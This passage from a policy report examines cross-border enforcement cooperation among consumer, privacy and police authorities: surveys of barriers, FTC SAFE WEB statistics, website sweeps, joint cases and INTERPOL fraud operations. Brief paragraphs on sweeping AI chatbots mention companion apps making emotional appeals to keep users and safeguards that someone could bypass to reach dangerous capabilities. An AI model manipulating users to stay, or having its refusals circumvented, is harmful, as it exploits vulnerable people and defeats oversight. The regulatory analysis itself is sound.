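Data protection authorities answered similar questions in 2025. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, drew up a questionnaire that April. It went to authorities in the European Economic Area (EEA) and in countries whose privacy protection the European Commission considers essentially equivalent to the EU's. Kastlová analysed 18 authorities' replies, some of which came from a parallel questionnaire for the G7 countries. She submitted her report in September 2025, and the Board published it in February 2026. Unlike the OECD's figures, hers exclude cooperation that EU law requires within the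 EEA.

Half of the 18 authorities had at most one formal case with a third-country authority in five years, and none had ever used its investigative powers on behalf of a foreign data protection authority. Yet most said they could in theory, usually under certain conditions. Kastlová lists ten such authorities, including those of France, Germany, Canada, the UK and the United States. The FTC has gathered evidence for other foreign agencies under the SAFE WEB Act, so the finding that none had used these powers applies only to help for data protection authorities.

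Kastlová offers four likely reasons. Some authorities face legal barriers that they cannot remove themselves. Others lack staff, including one that had a single inspector and no international department. Some do not fully use their powers, and some have less need for foreign help.

The last of these reasons makes the finding harder to interpret. The questionnaire asked authorities which investigative powers they had used for others, but not how many requests they had received or refused. An authority that had received no requests would therefore have the same record as one that had refused them all. More than half said they would benefit from some kind of investigative assistance, such as collecting evidence or delivering documents, so there is some demand. Authorities may want this help but not ask because they expect a refusal, or because preparing a request takes too long.

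### Reading secrecy too strictly

Some of the legal barriers may exist only in how an authority interprets the law. Kastlová found that countries do not share a definition of confidential information and that many national laws do not define it clearly, so authorities must decide for themselves what it covers. Some treat almost everything they receive as confidential, even where their national law does not require it.

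European authorities also often cited their duty of professional secrecy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kastlová replies that the GDPR also provides for international assistance. She argues that the legislature cannot have meant professional secrecy to rule out all exchanges of information, because that provision would then have no effect. She concludes that authorities may share information for enforcement purposes as long as proper safeguards are in place.

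The replies on personal data also suggest that authorities are more cautious than their laws require. The EEA authorities reported no specific legal restrictions beyond the GDPR on sharing it with foreign counterparts. Yet only one of all the authorities surveyed said it would share personal data in practice. The British authority did not think it necessary to share the personal data in complaints, but four others said that sharing complaints, including personal data, would be useful.

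Kastlová's argument about the GDPR is persuasive, though she does not say how many authorities take the stricter view. Their caution is understandable, because officials will rarely get into trouble for withholding a file from a foreign agency, but if they share one unlawfully they may face a complaint from the company or, under the British rules on consumer and competition cases, prosecution. Kastlová recommends guidance on what counts as confidential information and a template agreement for sharing it. Both would be much quicker to produce than new legislation, but neither would help the Korean authority, which said it may not share any investigation material with third parties.

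### Why the rankings differ

The surveys agree on the main obstacles but rank them differently. The data protection authorities mentioned legal barriers most often, followed by resources, which five of the 18 raised specifically. Reciprocity and dual unlawfulness came third, ahead of organisational problems such as the lack of an international team. Riefa also emphasises the law, writing that cross-border enforcement by public authorities often fails at the outset because it has no legal basis. Resources came first in the 2017 survey, but the OECD's own 2021 toolkit singles out a lack of legal authority, as one would expect in a document meant to support new legislation.

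Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the surveys asked about barriers. The OECD presented a fixed list and asked how serious each item was. Kastlová ranked barriers by how often they came up in mostly open-ended answers. Several of the questions behind her report were directly about legal barriers to sharing information or limits on investigative powers, but none were directly about money or staff. An authority short of staff had to raise the subject itself, usually in reply to a general question about what limited its cooperation.

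The categories differed as well. The OECD scored six barriers separately, and four of them concern the law: legal power, privacy, confidentiality and incompatible legal systems. Kastlová put most such problems under a single heading, which unsurprisingly ranked first. If the OECD had offered "legal barriers" as one option, it might have ranked first there too.

The respondents also had different kinds of cooperation in mind. European law had already settled many of the legal questions for any consumer authority that answered the OECD with the CPC Network in mind, so such an authority was more likely to complain about staff and money. The data protection authorities were describing cooperation outside the EEA, where they often have no comparable legal framework. An authority that cannot legally share a file has less reason to worry about having the staff to prepare it. The two rankings may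 therefore be compatible. Legal limits may matter most where countries have not yet agreed on rules, and resources may matter more once they have.

For its 2022 report, UNCTAD surveyed 13 authorities about their problems with cross-border online sales. The problems they most often mentioned in carrying out orders were traders who ignored them or could not be found, and consumers who knew too little about the traders. The next most common was a lack of cooperation agreements or of laws on overseas cooperation. Sweden and Germany reported few legal problems within the EU, which fits the idea that a shared legal framework changes what authorities complain about.

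These samples are too small to rank the barriers precisely. Each authority accounts for nearly 4% of the answers on barriers in the OECD survey, almost 6% of Kastlová's sample and nearly 8% of UNCTAD's. Authorities interested in international work may also be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

Self-reporting adds uncertainty, because an authority's answer depends on how it understands the question. Colombia told the OECD that it required reciprocity before providing investigative assistance, which implies that it could provide some. It later told UNCTAD that it had no specific legal framework for investigative assistance arrangements with foreign consumer agencies. Both answers may be correct, but someone who read only the first would think Colombia more able to help than someone who read only the second.

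Records of individual requests would be better evidence. If authorities recorded how many requests they sent and received, how long each took and why they refused some, researchers could tell whether the law or a lack of staff had stopped a particular case. Neither the OECD's questionnaire nor the one behind Kastlová's report asked for this information.

### Figures from 2017

Authorities supplied the OECD's figures on barriers more than nine years ago, before AI chatbots became common consumer products. Since then, the EU has adopted its current regulation on consumer enforcement, and Britain's 2024 Act has let its regulators gather evidence for foreign counterparts. Lack of legal power may now be a less common barrier in the countries that have changed their laws.

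A newer round of the survey may exist. UNCTAD's 2022 report refers to "recent OECD surveys", citing the OECD's 2021 toolkit. But the OECD's 2024 background note for a meeting of consumer ministers still used the 2017 answers to describe the barriers. The OECD warned in its original report that a lack of resources could become an even greater obstacle as cross-border sales grew. The 2024 note has no later ranking to check that prediction against.

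## What agency counts and website sweeps show

Surveys of officials give only a rough idea of how often authorities help one another. The FTC has kept count because Congress ordered it to report on its use of the SAFE WEB Act. By October 2023, the FTC had shared confidential or compelled material from its files 175 times, with 43 law enforcement agencies in 20 countries. It had also issued more than 140 civil investigative demands for 21 foreign agencies from eight countries, in 67 investigations, and had brought at least 145 enforcement actions of its own with a public cross-border element.

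The size of these totals depends on what is counted. The FTC also told Congress that it had assisted or shared information with foreign agencies in more than 300 instances. That figure seems to count each of the 140 legal demands separately, since 175 plus 140 is 315. Counting the 67 investigations instead would give 242.

### Ten exchanges a year

Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's complaint database, received 2,131,592 cross-border fraud complaints between January 2009 and June 2023, or about 147,000 a year. The FTC shared protected material 175 times in nearly 17 years, which is about ten times a year, or roughly once for every 14,000 complaints.

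This is not a success rate, because one investigation can deal with thousands of complaints, as happened when American customers complained about late deliveries by the clothing retailer Fashion Nova. Many other complaints need no evidence from abroad. Between 2019 and mid-2023, more than three fifths of the cross-border complaints were from people in other countries about American businesses, which the FTC can investigate with its ordinary powers. The 175 instances also leave out the evidence foreign agencies gave the FTC.

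The gateway has carried an average of ten exchanges a year, a plausible workload for a tool that investigators keep for selected cases. If AI regulators expected to exchange confidential files every week, they would need about five times that volume.

Nor has the traffic grown much. The FTC's *The U.S. SAFE WEB Act* (2009) covers the first three years, and subtracting its figures from the 2023 totals gives the later pace:

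| | December 2006 to December 2009 | December 2009 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of protected material | 38 (about 13 a year) | 137 (about 10 a year) |
| Legal demands for foreign agencies | 23 (about 8 a year) | more than 117 (about 8 a year) |
| Investigations in which the FTC made those demands | 11 (about 4 a year) | 56 (about 4 a year) |

The comparison is approximate, because the earlier report counted requests the FTC answered and the later one counted "instances", and one request could lead to several instances. Still, annual cross-border complaints nearly tripled between 2009 and 2022, while formal cooperation stayed roughly level. The totals don't show why; foreign agencies may have asked for little, or the FTC may have had too few staff to do more.

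### What a complaint count measures

Complaints rose partly because of how the FTC collects them. Cross-border complaints from all countries rose from 81,600 in 2015 to 269,017 in 2022, but those from American consumers only from 51,408 to 56,117. Almost all the growth therefore came from people outside the United States. The FTC attributes part of a jump in 2021 to a foreign organisation that had begun sending it complaints, and part to the pandemic.

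Reported losses show an increase that the number of American complaints does not. American consumers reported losing $73 million to cross-border fraud in 2015 and $784 million in 2022. The median loss was about $500 in both years, so a minority of very large losses probably accounts for most of the increase.

The FTC classes a complaint as cross-border only if the consumer lists different countries for themselves and the company. In 2022 it could not classify 39% of its fraud reports, often because the consumer did not know where the company was. Fraudsters hide their location with false caller ID and fake social media profiles. The database also omits most victims. In FTC-sponsored surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints.

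The published numbers also need checking. The FTC's chart shows 297,512 cross-border complaints for the first half of 2023, but the total of 2,131,592 is correct only if that figure is halved to 148,756. The chart may mistakenly show a full-year estimate.

The FTC presented these figures while asking Congress to make the SAFE WEB Act permanent. Many complaints suggested a serious problem and many exchanges suggested a useful law, so the agency had a reason to present both counts as generously as it honestly could. This incentive is not evidence that the counts are false. Congress had also specified some of what the FTC must report, which limited its freedom to choose flattering measures.

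### Figures since 2023

Later figures use different units. The FTC's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025* mentions enforcement assistance on 41 consumer matters that year. That figure probably covers much more than sharing protected files, so although it is about four times the earlier pace of sharing, sharing itself may not have increased. The FTC's *Data Quality Appendix* (2026) describes a similar measure in the agency's new strategic plan, which counts any consumer case in which the FTC obtained evidence from abroad, exchanged other help or cooperated with foreign agencies on enforcement.

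In March 2026 the FTC told Congress that it had brought about 150 cross-border enforcement actions in two decades, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The difference of five from the October 2023 figure of "at least 145" is not a reliable count of new actions, because both figures are imprecise. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) adds, from the same testimony, that fraud reports rose from 2.6 million in 2024 to roughly 3 million in 2025. Those totals include domestic fraud, so they cannot be used to extend the cross-border series.

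Econsumer.gov might seem a better source, but ICPEN's description of it gives no complaint totals from which outsiders could follow the trend.

### Activity and results

A count can also miss the effect of a power that an agency rarely has to use. In the SAFE WEB Act's first three years, the FTC never asked a judge to stop a company from warning a suspect about a demand for evidence, so a count of those court orders would be zero. But some companies that had planned to warn their customers agreed not to after FTC staff told them the agency could seek such an order.

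Money is an imperfect measure for a similar reason. The FTC warns in its *Data Quality Appendix* that when it stops a scam early, fewer people lose money and there is less to refund. An authority judged on refunds would therefore look better if it let the scam run longer. This problem would be much greater for an AI regulator trying to prevent a rare disaster, since its best result would be that the disaster never happened.

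Tracing requests to their outcomes is more informative. In its 2009 report, the FTC linked its 38 answered requests to more than 17 enforcement actions by American and foreign authorities. One request may have contributed to several actions, and some of those actions might have gone ahead anyway. Even so, the figure connects file sharing to later enforcement, which the total of 175 does not.

### How authorities run a sweep

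Complaints reach an authority only when a consumer notices a problem and reports it, whereas in a sweep authorities look for a practice themselves. According to ICPEN's *International Internet Sweep Day*, sweeps aim to produce a list of suspicious sites for later enforcement or education. ICPEN also hopes to show traders that authorities are watching and to raise the profile of the agencies taking part.

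GPEN (2024) described the procedure in detail after a sweep for dark patterns. Canada's privacy commissioner coordinated it and wrote a common questionnaire with the other participants. Each authority then chose which websites and apps to examine. From 29 January to 2 February 2024, its staff used them as an ordinary person would, for example by trying to find the privacy settings or delete an account. They recorded what they found, and the organisers combined the answers into worldwide percentages.

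ICPEN and GPEN coordinated their sweeps for the first time, running them in the same week. In the ICPEN sweep, 27 consumer authorities from 26 countries examined the websites and apps of 642 traders offering subscription services. ICPEN (2024) reported that 75.7% of the traders used at least one dark pattern and 66.8% used two or more. In the GPEN sweep, 26 data protection authorities examined 1,010 websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 97% of them.

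Much of that 97% comes from privacy policies. GPEN counted a policy as a dark pattern if it exceeded 3,000 words or used technical or confusing language, and 89% of policies did. It acknowledged that legal requirements can make a policy long. Practices that most people would recognise as manipulative were less common. Reviewers met obstacles in 39% of their interactions and repeated prompts in 14%, though a brief visit was unlikely to reveal nagging that builds up over time.

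ICPEN wrote that the traders "employed" dark patterns, while the FTC wrote more cautiously that a large share of the sites "may use" them. The FTC also noted in its announcement, copied in beSpacific's *Results of Review of Use of Dark Patterns Affecting Subscription Services, Privacy*, that the results included no finding on whether the practices were unlawful.

A sweep also cannot measure how much a design influences people, which takes an experiment. The OECD's *Protecting and empowering consumers in the digital transition* (2024) describes one in which participants were told they had been signed up to a fictitious streaming service. When the accept and cancel buttons were equally prominent, 47.4% accepted the subscription, compared with 72.9% when the accept button stood out more. With both kinds of evidence, an authority can judge how common a practice is and whether it is worth pursuing.

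### Games, children and AI influencers

According to Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, 22 authorities took part in ICPEN's 2025 sweep of mobile and online games, which ran from 31 March to 11 April. They examined 439 games, and ICPEN (2025) reported that 46% contained loot boxes, which are randomised prizes that players can buy or earn. Only 30% of the games with loot boxes disclosed them on the download page. This is one of the stronger kinds of sweep result because two reviewers comparing the same game and page should reach the same answer, whereas deciding whether a notification amounts to pressure takes more judgement.

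In November 2025, 27 data protection authorities examined 876 websites and apps that children use, and GPEN (2026) published the results the following March. Reviewers got round age checks in 72% of the cases where they reported whether they could, usually where the service only asked users for their age. The sample included AI products, but GPEN grouped them with dating and sports news in a miscellaneous category and did not give separate results for them.

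AI was a larger part of ICPEN's 2026 sweep, which covered advertising by social media influencers. Twenty authorities examined 228 influencers, according to NATCP's *Consumer protection authorities around the world have investigated the activities of influencers*, a release from one of the two Hungarian authorities involved. Of the influencers examined, 34 were virtual (computer-generated characters) and 35 were people or accounts that used AI-generated content. About two thirds of the virtual influencers made clear that they were not human, but 53% had posted promotions that gave the impression they had tried the product.

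Among the influencers using AI-generated content, 69% did not disclose it or did so inadequately. That is about 24 of 35, so judging three borderline cases differently would have changed the result by nearly nine percentage points. The Greek Ministry of Development's *Νέα διεθνής έρευνα αναδεικνύει την ανάγκη για μεγαλύτερη διαφάνεια στο μάρκετινγκ* (2026) dropped the distinction between inadequate disclosure and none, stating that seven in ten did not inform consumers.

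Reviewers could count only the AI content they recognised. The Hungarian experts described images as "likely" generated with AI. An influencer whose undisclosed fakes passed as photographs would have been recorded as using no AI. The true rate of non-disclosure may therefore be higher than 69%. As the technology improves, the rate measured in sweeps of this kind could fall merely because reviewers recognise less of the AI content.

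### Who chooses the sample, and who judges it

None of these sweeps took a random sample of the market, so a pooled percentage describes only the services the authorities selected. In the 2025 privacy sweep, Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA) reviewed 35 platforms used by local children, which means one small jurisdiction supplied 4% of the worldwide total. Several authorities may also have examined the same popular app, and GPEN warns that the number of distinct services may be lower than 876.

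The authorities also selected influencers for different reasons. NATCP said that authorities had chosen influencers with various audience sizes and subjects to get an unbiased picture. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre (CRPC) concentrated on influencers who might be advertising prohibited or sensitive products, such as tobacco and gambling. That is a sensible way to find offenders, but combining such a sample with a more representative one makes the overall rate hard to interpret.

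A common questionnaire makes reviewers more consistent but still leaves them discretion. The children's privacy sweep asked reviewers whether they would be comfortable with a child using each service, and they said no for 41% of services. GPEN describes this as a subjective assessment. Reviewers typically spent around 30 minutes on each service, and the organisers state that the sweep "is not a scientific study". If two authorities independently reviewed a small set of the same services, the organisers could measure how often they disagreed.

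The results on account deletion suggest how much the sample and the wording of questions can matter. In 2024, GPEN's reviewers could find the option to delete an account on 45% of services. In November 2025, they rated deletion as accessible on 64%, but they were looking at services that children use and answering a different question. GPEN still called the two results consistent. It also reported an improvement from 29% in a similar children's sweep in 2015. A change that large probably reflects some real progress, but in 2025 the authorities did not go back to the same services, and they asked more detailed questions.

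A broad finding is more credible when separate sweeps agree on it. In ICPEN's 2026 sweep, about one in five influencers consistently disclosed their advertising, and the Greek ministry notes that a European sweep of 576 influencers in 2023 put the figure at 20%. Both sweeps could have the same selection bias, but it would still be surprising if most influencers were disclosing their advertising properly.

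### Whether enforcement followed

Latvia's CRPC provides a rare account of what happened after a sweep. Of the ten influencers it reviewed, seven needed no further action. It kept two under observation and opened a preventive case on the other. It found no significant violations, even though the worldwide results suggested that four in five influencers failed to disclose advertising consistently. Latvian influencers may behave better than most, or the CRPC may have regarded many incomplete labels as too minor to pursue.

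Formal inspections produce different numbers from sweeps because an inspector must decide whether someone broke the law. In 2025, Hungarian authorities carried out 25 inspections of advertising aimed at children and found violations in three. The sample and subject differed from those of the 2026 sweep, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But an authority would attract less attention by announcing a 12% violation rate than by announcing that 80% of influencers fall short.

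GPEN states that its sweeps are not investigations and do not conclusively identify breaches of the law, though they may lead to guidance or enforcement. ICPEN named no companies in its games report and recommended more action by industry, regulators and legislators. To find out whether the practices stopped, authorities would need to keep the list of traders, record which ones they contacted or penalised, and check every trader on the list again a year later. Including some traders that nobody had contacted would help separate the effect of the sweep from changes in the market.

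### What a sweep of AI chatbots could find

Parts of this method would work well for chatbots. Reviewers could check whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine, whether its age check works, and how many steps it takes to cancel a subscription or delete a conversation. They could also test what happens when a user tries to leave a companion app. In the 2024 privacy sweep, 29% of websites and apps used emotional language to dissuade people from deleting their accounts, and a chatbot that has talked to someone for months could make a far more personal appeal.

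Authorities could go further and put the same questions to every chatbot. For example, a reviewer could claim to be 13 and ask for an extreme diet. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a website shows most visitors much the same page, so reviewers would have to repeat each question and record the date, language, account settings and model version. Otherwise, a difference between the Norwegian and Japanese results might reflect an update released during the sweep.

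Even a careful sweep would miss most rare failures. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, and 20 authorities hold 50 typical test conversations each. They would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure even once in those 1,000 conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. If the authorities saw no failures, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in 1,000. Testing the situations in which failures seem most likely would improve their chances, but the result would no longer estimate how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

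A half-hour visit is also too short to observe a relationship that develops over weeks. Some practices are invisible to users however long the visit lasts. GPEN therefore excluded manipulation built into a service's algorithms from its 2024 results, and the OECD notes that regulators may lack access to companies' experimental data and the outputs of their algorithms. A reviewer can see that a companion app sends a message at midnight, but only the company's records would show that it tested several messages and kept the one that lonely users were least likely to ignore.

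The method is weakest for dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot refuses to help a reviewer with a biological weapon, its safeguards have worked on that request. The refusal shows little about what the underlying model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, and nothing about more capable models that the developer has not released. To test for those capabilities, an authority would need specialists and either the developer's cooperation or the legal power to demand access.

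## How joint fraud and privacy cases were run

Individual cases show how evidence passes between authorities and what customers get in the end. Some of the best-documented cases involve data breaches, misleading ticket sales and fake prizes.

### Two data breaches

In July 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team announced that they had broken into Avid Life Media, the Toronto company behind AshleyMadison.com, a dating site for people seeking affairs. They threatened to expose the site's users unless the company closed it and one other site. According to the official findings quoted in *Ashley Madison Data Breach* (2016), the company reported the breach to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada five days later, at the office's invitation. The company did not meet the hackers' demand, and in August they published details of about 36 million accounts.

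Canada's privacy commissioner and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) jointly investigated Ashley Madison under both countries' privacy laws, according to OAIC's *Ashley Madison joint investigation*. The FTC ran its own investigation, using the SAFE WEB Act to share information with both offices, and they contributed to its case in return. The summary of the FTC's 2023 report to Congress lists Canada and the United Kingdom as participants, but the report's fuller account lists Canada and Australia. *Ashley Madison saga gets its enforcement postscript*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, also lists Canada and Australia, so the reference to the United Kingdom is probably a mistake.

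The company then settled with each authority separately. In August 2016 it signed a compliance agreement with the Canadian commissioner and an enforceable undertaking with the Australian one. These allowed courts to enforce the two offices' recommendations, according to *Ashley Madison investigation by Canada and Australia results in compliance agreement* (2016). This was especially useful in Canada, where the Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes the commissioner as an ombudsman.

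In December the company settled with the FTC and several American states, which had accused it of misleading users about security, charging them to delete profiles that it then kept, and using fake profiles to attract customers. Consumerist's *Once a cheater* reported a nominal settlement of $8.75 million, but UPI (2016) reported that the company would pay $1.6 million, half of it to the FTC. Even if users had received all $1.6 million, they would have gotten about four cents per account. The company also had to improve its security, but users' data had already been online for more than a year.

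The Canadian office worked in a similar way with the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) after a breach at 23andMe, a Californian company that sells DNA tests. In 2023 a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to enter customer accounts and obtained data on nearly seven million people. The two offices announced a joint investigation in June 2024 and reported a year later that the company's security had been inadequate. The ICO fined it £2.31 million, but Canadian privacy law gives the Canadian commissioner no power to impose fines. A joint investigation can spare two authorities from establishing the same facts twice, but each still has only its own legal powers. The British fine did not compensate customers, who had to seek compensation from a company that had filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

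### American evidence for a British case

In November 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began enforcement action against four ticket resale websites, according to the CMA's *Secondary ticketing websites*. Three promised changes in April 2018. The fourth, viagogo, did not agree to everything the CMA wanted, and the CMA took it to court on 31 August 2018.

The defendant, viagogo AG, was Swiss, but its parent company and several affiliates were American. On 13 September the FTC used its SAFE WEB powers to send legal demands to the American companies on the CMA's behalf. The FTC counts six demands, but viagogo's *Petition to Limit Civil Investigative Demands* (2018), which five of the companies filed, mentions five, so a sixth recipient may not have joined the petition. According to the petition, the demands contained about 140 questions and 50 document requests.

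The companies agreed to answer most of the requests but objected to identifying their private investors, handing over agreements with six named individuals, disclosing their annual revenues, and searching for communications about the British case, many of which they expected to be legally privileged. They argued that they were not parties to that case and that their ownership and revenues had nothing to do with whether a Swiss company's website had misled British ticket buyers. FTC staff replied that the investor details, agreements and revenues were relevant to theories of liability and to possible remedies. That seems reasonable, since an authority seeking refunds needs to know which company in a group controls the money. The companies had won a 30-day extension of the deadline for objections and filed them on the last day.

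The dispute ended without a ruling. The companies had already produced some information, which the FTC passed to the CMA. On 27 November the CMA obtained a court order with viagogo's consent, and the FTC withdrew its demands.

It is hard to tell how much the American evidence contributed. Viagogo's American companies said the group's foreign companies had already gone through extensive disclosure in the British case. The CMA's published chronology does not mention the FTC, although authorities often do not reveal their sources. The prospect of a second legal fight in the United States may also have encouraged viagogo to settle.

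The order, which the CMA published, gave viagogo until 17 January 2019 to change its website. The CMA found that viagogo had not fully complied and warned in March that it was preparing contempt proceedings. It suspended those preparations in September, after viagogo had fixed the remaining problems. The order also required a review of claims that viagogo had refused between January 2016 and November 2018. The CMA said that by July 2019 viagogo had paid more than £400,000 to customers whose claims it had wrongly refused. The BBC's *Viagogo sidesteps legal action with website fixes* reported that the CMA's chief executive welcomed the new website but complained that the changes had taken far too long.

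The CMA opened another investigation in November 2025, into how viagogo presents mandatory fees (CMA, *viagogo*, 2025). One of the two companies under investigation is viagogo Entertainment Inc., which had objected to the FTC's demands seven years earlier, partly because it was not a party to the British case.

### Refunds in more than 50 countries

Two men ran Next-Gen, a sweepstakes business, from the United States. It sent tens of millions of personalised letters telling people that they had won, or were likely to win, a large cash prize, and asking for a fee of $9 to $139.99. The FTC and the state of Missouri sued in February 2018 and put the losses at more than $110 million. Complaints had shown how long the scheme had been running and how many countries it had reached.

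Because the operators were in the United States, the FTC could sue them in an American court without relying on a foreign one. They agreed to forfeit $30 million and accept a permanent ban from prize promotions.

Foreign authorities were more useful when the FTC distributed the money. The FTC gave some of them information from its files and coordinated with counterparts in 18 countries on what to tell victims. Someone who has lost money to a fake prize letter has good reason to throw away another foreign letter promising money, and may be more willing to believe an authority in their own country.

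In July 2022 the FTC announced refunds of almost $25 million, or about 22% of the estimated losses. People in the United States and Canada received cheques totalling $19.2 million, and victims in the UK received debit cards worth about $631,000. The FTC sent letters to victims in more than 50 other countries, telling them how to claim a total of $4.7 million through PayPal. The $4.7 million seems to be the amount offered, so people may have collected less.

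### Judgments without the money

Cases against a known defendant can still recover little. The promoters of Sanctuary Belize took in more than $100 million by selling lots in a promised luxury resort in Central America. An American court temporarily shut the scheme down in 2018 at the FTC's request, and the agency later won a judgment for more than $100 million. A Belizean bank accused of assisting the scheme agreed to pay $23 million and cease operations. But when the FTC began sending refunds in August 2023, nearly five years after the shutdown, the first round returned only about $10 million to 1,198 investors. Later rounds may return more. The FTC does not explain the gap, but some of the money had presumably gone into land and running costs abroad.

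The FTC's report describes other large judgments but gives no figures for refunds to victims. Jesse Willms and his co-defendants, most of them in Canada, allegedly took in more than $467 million through "free" trial offers that led to recurring charges. With help from Canadian investigators, the FTC won a $359 million judgment. In another case, callers in Canada posed as government and bank officials to obtain older Americans' bank details. Canadian police helped serve legal papers there, which helped the FTC win a $10.7 million judgment.

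Stopping a fraud is often easier than recovering the money. In 2008 the FTC noticed a series of complaints on econsumer.gov about a website selling supposed designer goods and alerted Australia's consumer authority. The operators were in China, but the domain registrar was Australian and quickly disabled the address after the authority contacted it. An Australian court froze the operators' assets, and some customers eventually received refunds.

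### What the successful cases share

Investigators knew whom to pursue in Ashley Madison, 23andMe, viagogo and Next-Gen. They also knew who ran Sanctuary Belize, but identifying the defendant is not enough to recover the money.

Whether authorities could reach a defendant's assets explains more of the difference. Next-Gen's operators had $30 million to forfeit in the United States. Authorities had other leverage over viagogo and Ashley Madison because both companies wanted to stay in business, unlike a fraudster who plans to disappear.

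The assets that agencies can reach may belong to someone other than the fraudster. In 2011 and 2012, victims of a Nigerian e-mail scam, most of them American or Canadian, sent more than $15 million to money transfer booths in Spain. The FTC and other agencies shared complaints with the Spanish police, who arrested 84 Western Union agents in July 2014. When the FTC sued Western Union in 2017 for failing to guard against fraud, it cited the Spanish agents as one example. The company forfeited $586 million in that much wider case, and the FTC distributed about $300 million to victims. Most fraudsters have far fewer assets than Western Union, and many are much harder to find.

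Similar laws are another common feature of the successful cases. But the SAFE WEB Act's similarity test would screen out most cases without them, so we can't tell from a list of SAFE WEB successes how much similar laws contributed.

Prior working relations probably help too. Of the 43 agencies that had received protected files from the FTC by mid-2023, 23 were Canadian or British. Familiarity may explain some of this, but so may a shared language, the volume of trade and the number of Canadian police forces. Kastlová found that cooperation between data protection authorities was also concentrated among a few countries.

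All these patterns come from cases that agencies chose to publicise. The FTC says it has conducted more than 450 investigations with international components, but its published list contains 145 enforcement actions. Some of the other investigations may have found nothing wrong, some may still have been open, and some may have failed for lack of foreign evidence. The FTC also notes that agencies it helps do not always tell it what happened next. The OECD used viagogo and Next-Gen, two cases the FTC had already publicised, as examples of successful cooperation for its 2024 meeting of consumer ministers.

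Without records of the requests that authorities refused or abandoned, the best-supported condition is that authorities can reach the assets, because this helps explain why Next-Gen and Sanctuary Belize, two frauds of similar size, had such different first payouts.

### Cloned voices, false endorsements and scam centres

AI makes it easier for fraudsters to impersonate others and harder for investigators to identify a defendant. INTERPOL (2026), which connects police forces in 196 countries, warned in March that AI agents could plan and carry out an entire fraud campaign, from researching targets to demanding a ransom. It estimated that fraud using AI was 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. It did not explain in its announcement how it made the comparison, and criminals may be using AI most in the schemes that were already the most profitable.

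Some criminals clone the voice of someone the victim trusts. In the Asia-Pacific region, criminals have imitated company executives on live phone calls to get fraudulent transfers approved, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). Kaye (2026), in *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime*, reports that criminals can buy tools that clone a voice or face from a few seconds of genuine material and use them to impersonate public figures, relatives or colleagues.

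Such tools also make it cheap to fabricate an endorsement, for example an advertisement in which a famous person appears to recommend an investment. The platform that carried the advertisement may hold useful evidence, since it should have a record of which account placed it and how the account holder paid. At the Global Fraud Summit that month, Google, Amazon, Meta and other technology companies committed to coordinated action against online scams, according to CADE's *INTERPOL launches global task force to combat financial fraud* (2026). For investigators, much will depend on how quickly the companies answer requests from abroad.

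Scam centres are harder to deal with. Large groups of people carry out online fraud at these sites, many of them coerced by the traffickers who brought them there, so the person defrauding a consumer may also be a victim. INTERPOL has found that traffickers took people from more than 60 countries to such centres. Police regularly close centres, but the leaders use intermediaries and shell companies to hide their involvement.

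### Police operations in 2025 and 2026

INTERPOL launched Operation Shadow Storm on 16 March 2026 to go after the networks behind the centres. The UK Home Office is funding this international task force, which will investigate the centres' frauds and their links to cybercrime and human trafficking. CADE reports that the task force will concentrate on Southeast Asia first. INTERPOL set no target for arrests or recovered money in its launch announcement, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the operation meets its aims.

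Results are available for three other operations:

| Operation | Dates | Countries and territories | Money intercepted or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAECHI VI | April to August 2025 | 40 | $439 million |
| First Light 2026 | 15 January to 30 April 2026 | 97 | $293 million |
| Serengeti III | 29 June to 31 August 2026 | 21 | more than $105 million |

The figures come from INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation* (2025), *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) and *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). They cover many kinds of online crime and do not separate out cases that involved AI. Intercepted money has not necessarily gone back to its owners.

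Police cooperation can include countries that take little part in the consumer networks. China's Ministry of Public Security funded First Light. The participants included the United States, Cambodia and Myanmar, as well as Russia and Brazil, neither of which belongs to ICPEN.

A central tool in these operations is Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), which INTERPOL launched in 2022. Police in the victim's country use INTERPOL's network to contact police in the country that received the money, who try to have the payment blocked before the fraudster can move it. According to INTERPOL (2024), I-GRIP had helped member countries intercept more than $500 million by April 2024.

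On 15 July 2024, a Singapore company received an e-mail that appeared to come from a supplier and asked for payment to a new bank account in Timor-Leste. The company transferred $42.3 million on 19 July and discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier said it had not been paid. Singapore's police asked for help through I-GRIP and recovered more than $40 million, according to Security On Screen's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. During HAECHI VI, Korean and Emirati police also used I-GRIP to return all of the $3.91 million that a steel company had sent to Dubai.

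These victims were companies that had each sent one large payment and noticed the fraud fairly soon. Someone who sends small sums to an imaginary partner for six months is much harder to help, because most of the money is gone by the time they complain.

Even impressive recoveries are small compared with total losses. INTERPOL estimates that fraud losses worldwide were $442 billion in 2025, according to Kaye. The $439 million recovered in HAECHI VI is about 0.1% of that. One operation lasting a few months isn't a measure of how much police recover worldwide, but ten of the same size in a year would still recover only about 1%.

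### Tracing the money or the model

During First Light, police in Eswatini found a replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs. Fraudsters had used it for video calls in which they posed as Brazil's Federal Police and persuaded people to transfer money for "safekeeping". AI might have produced the same scene without a physical set. Either way, a victim who had just sent money would first need to get the receiving account frozen.

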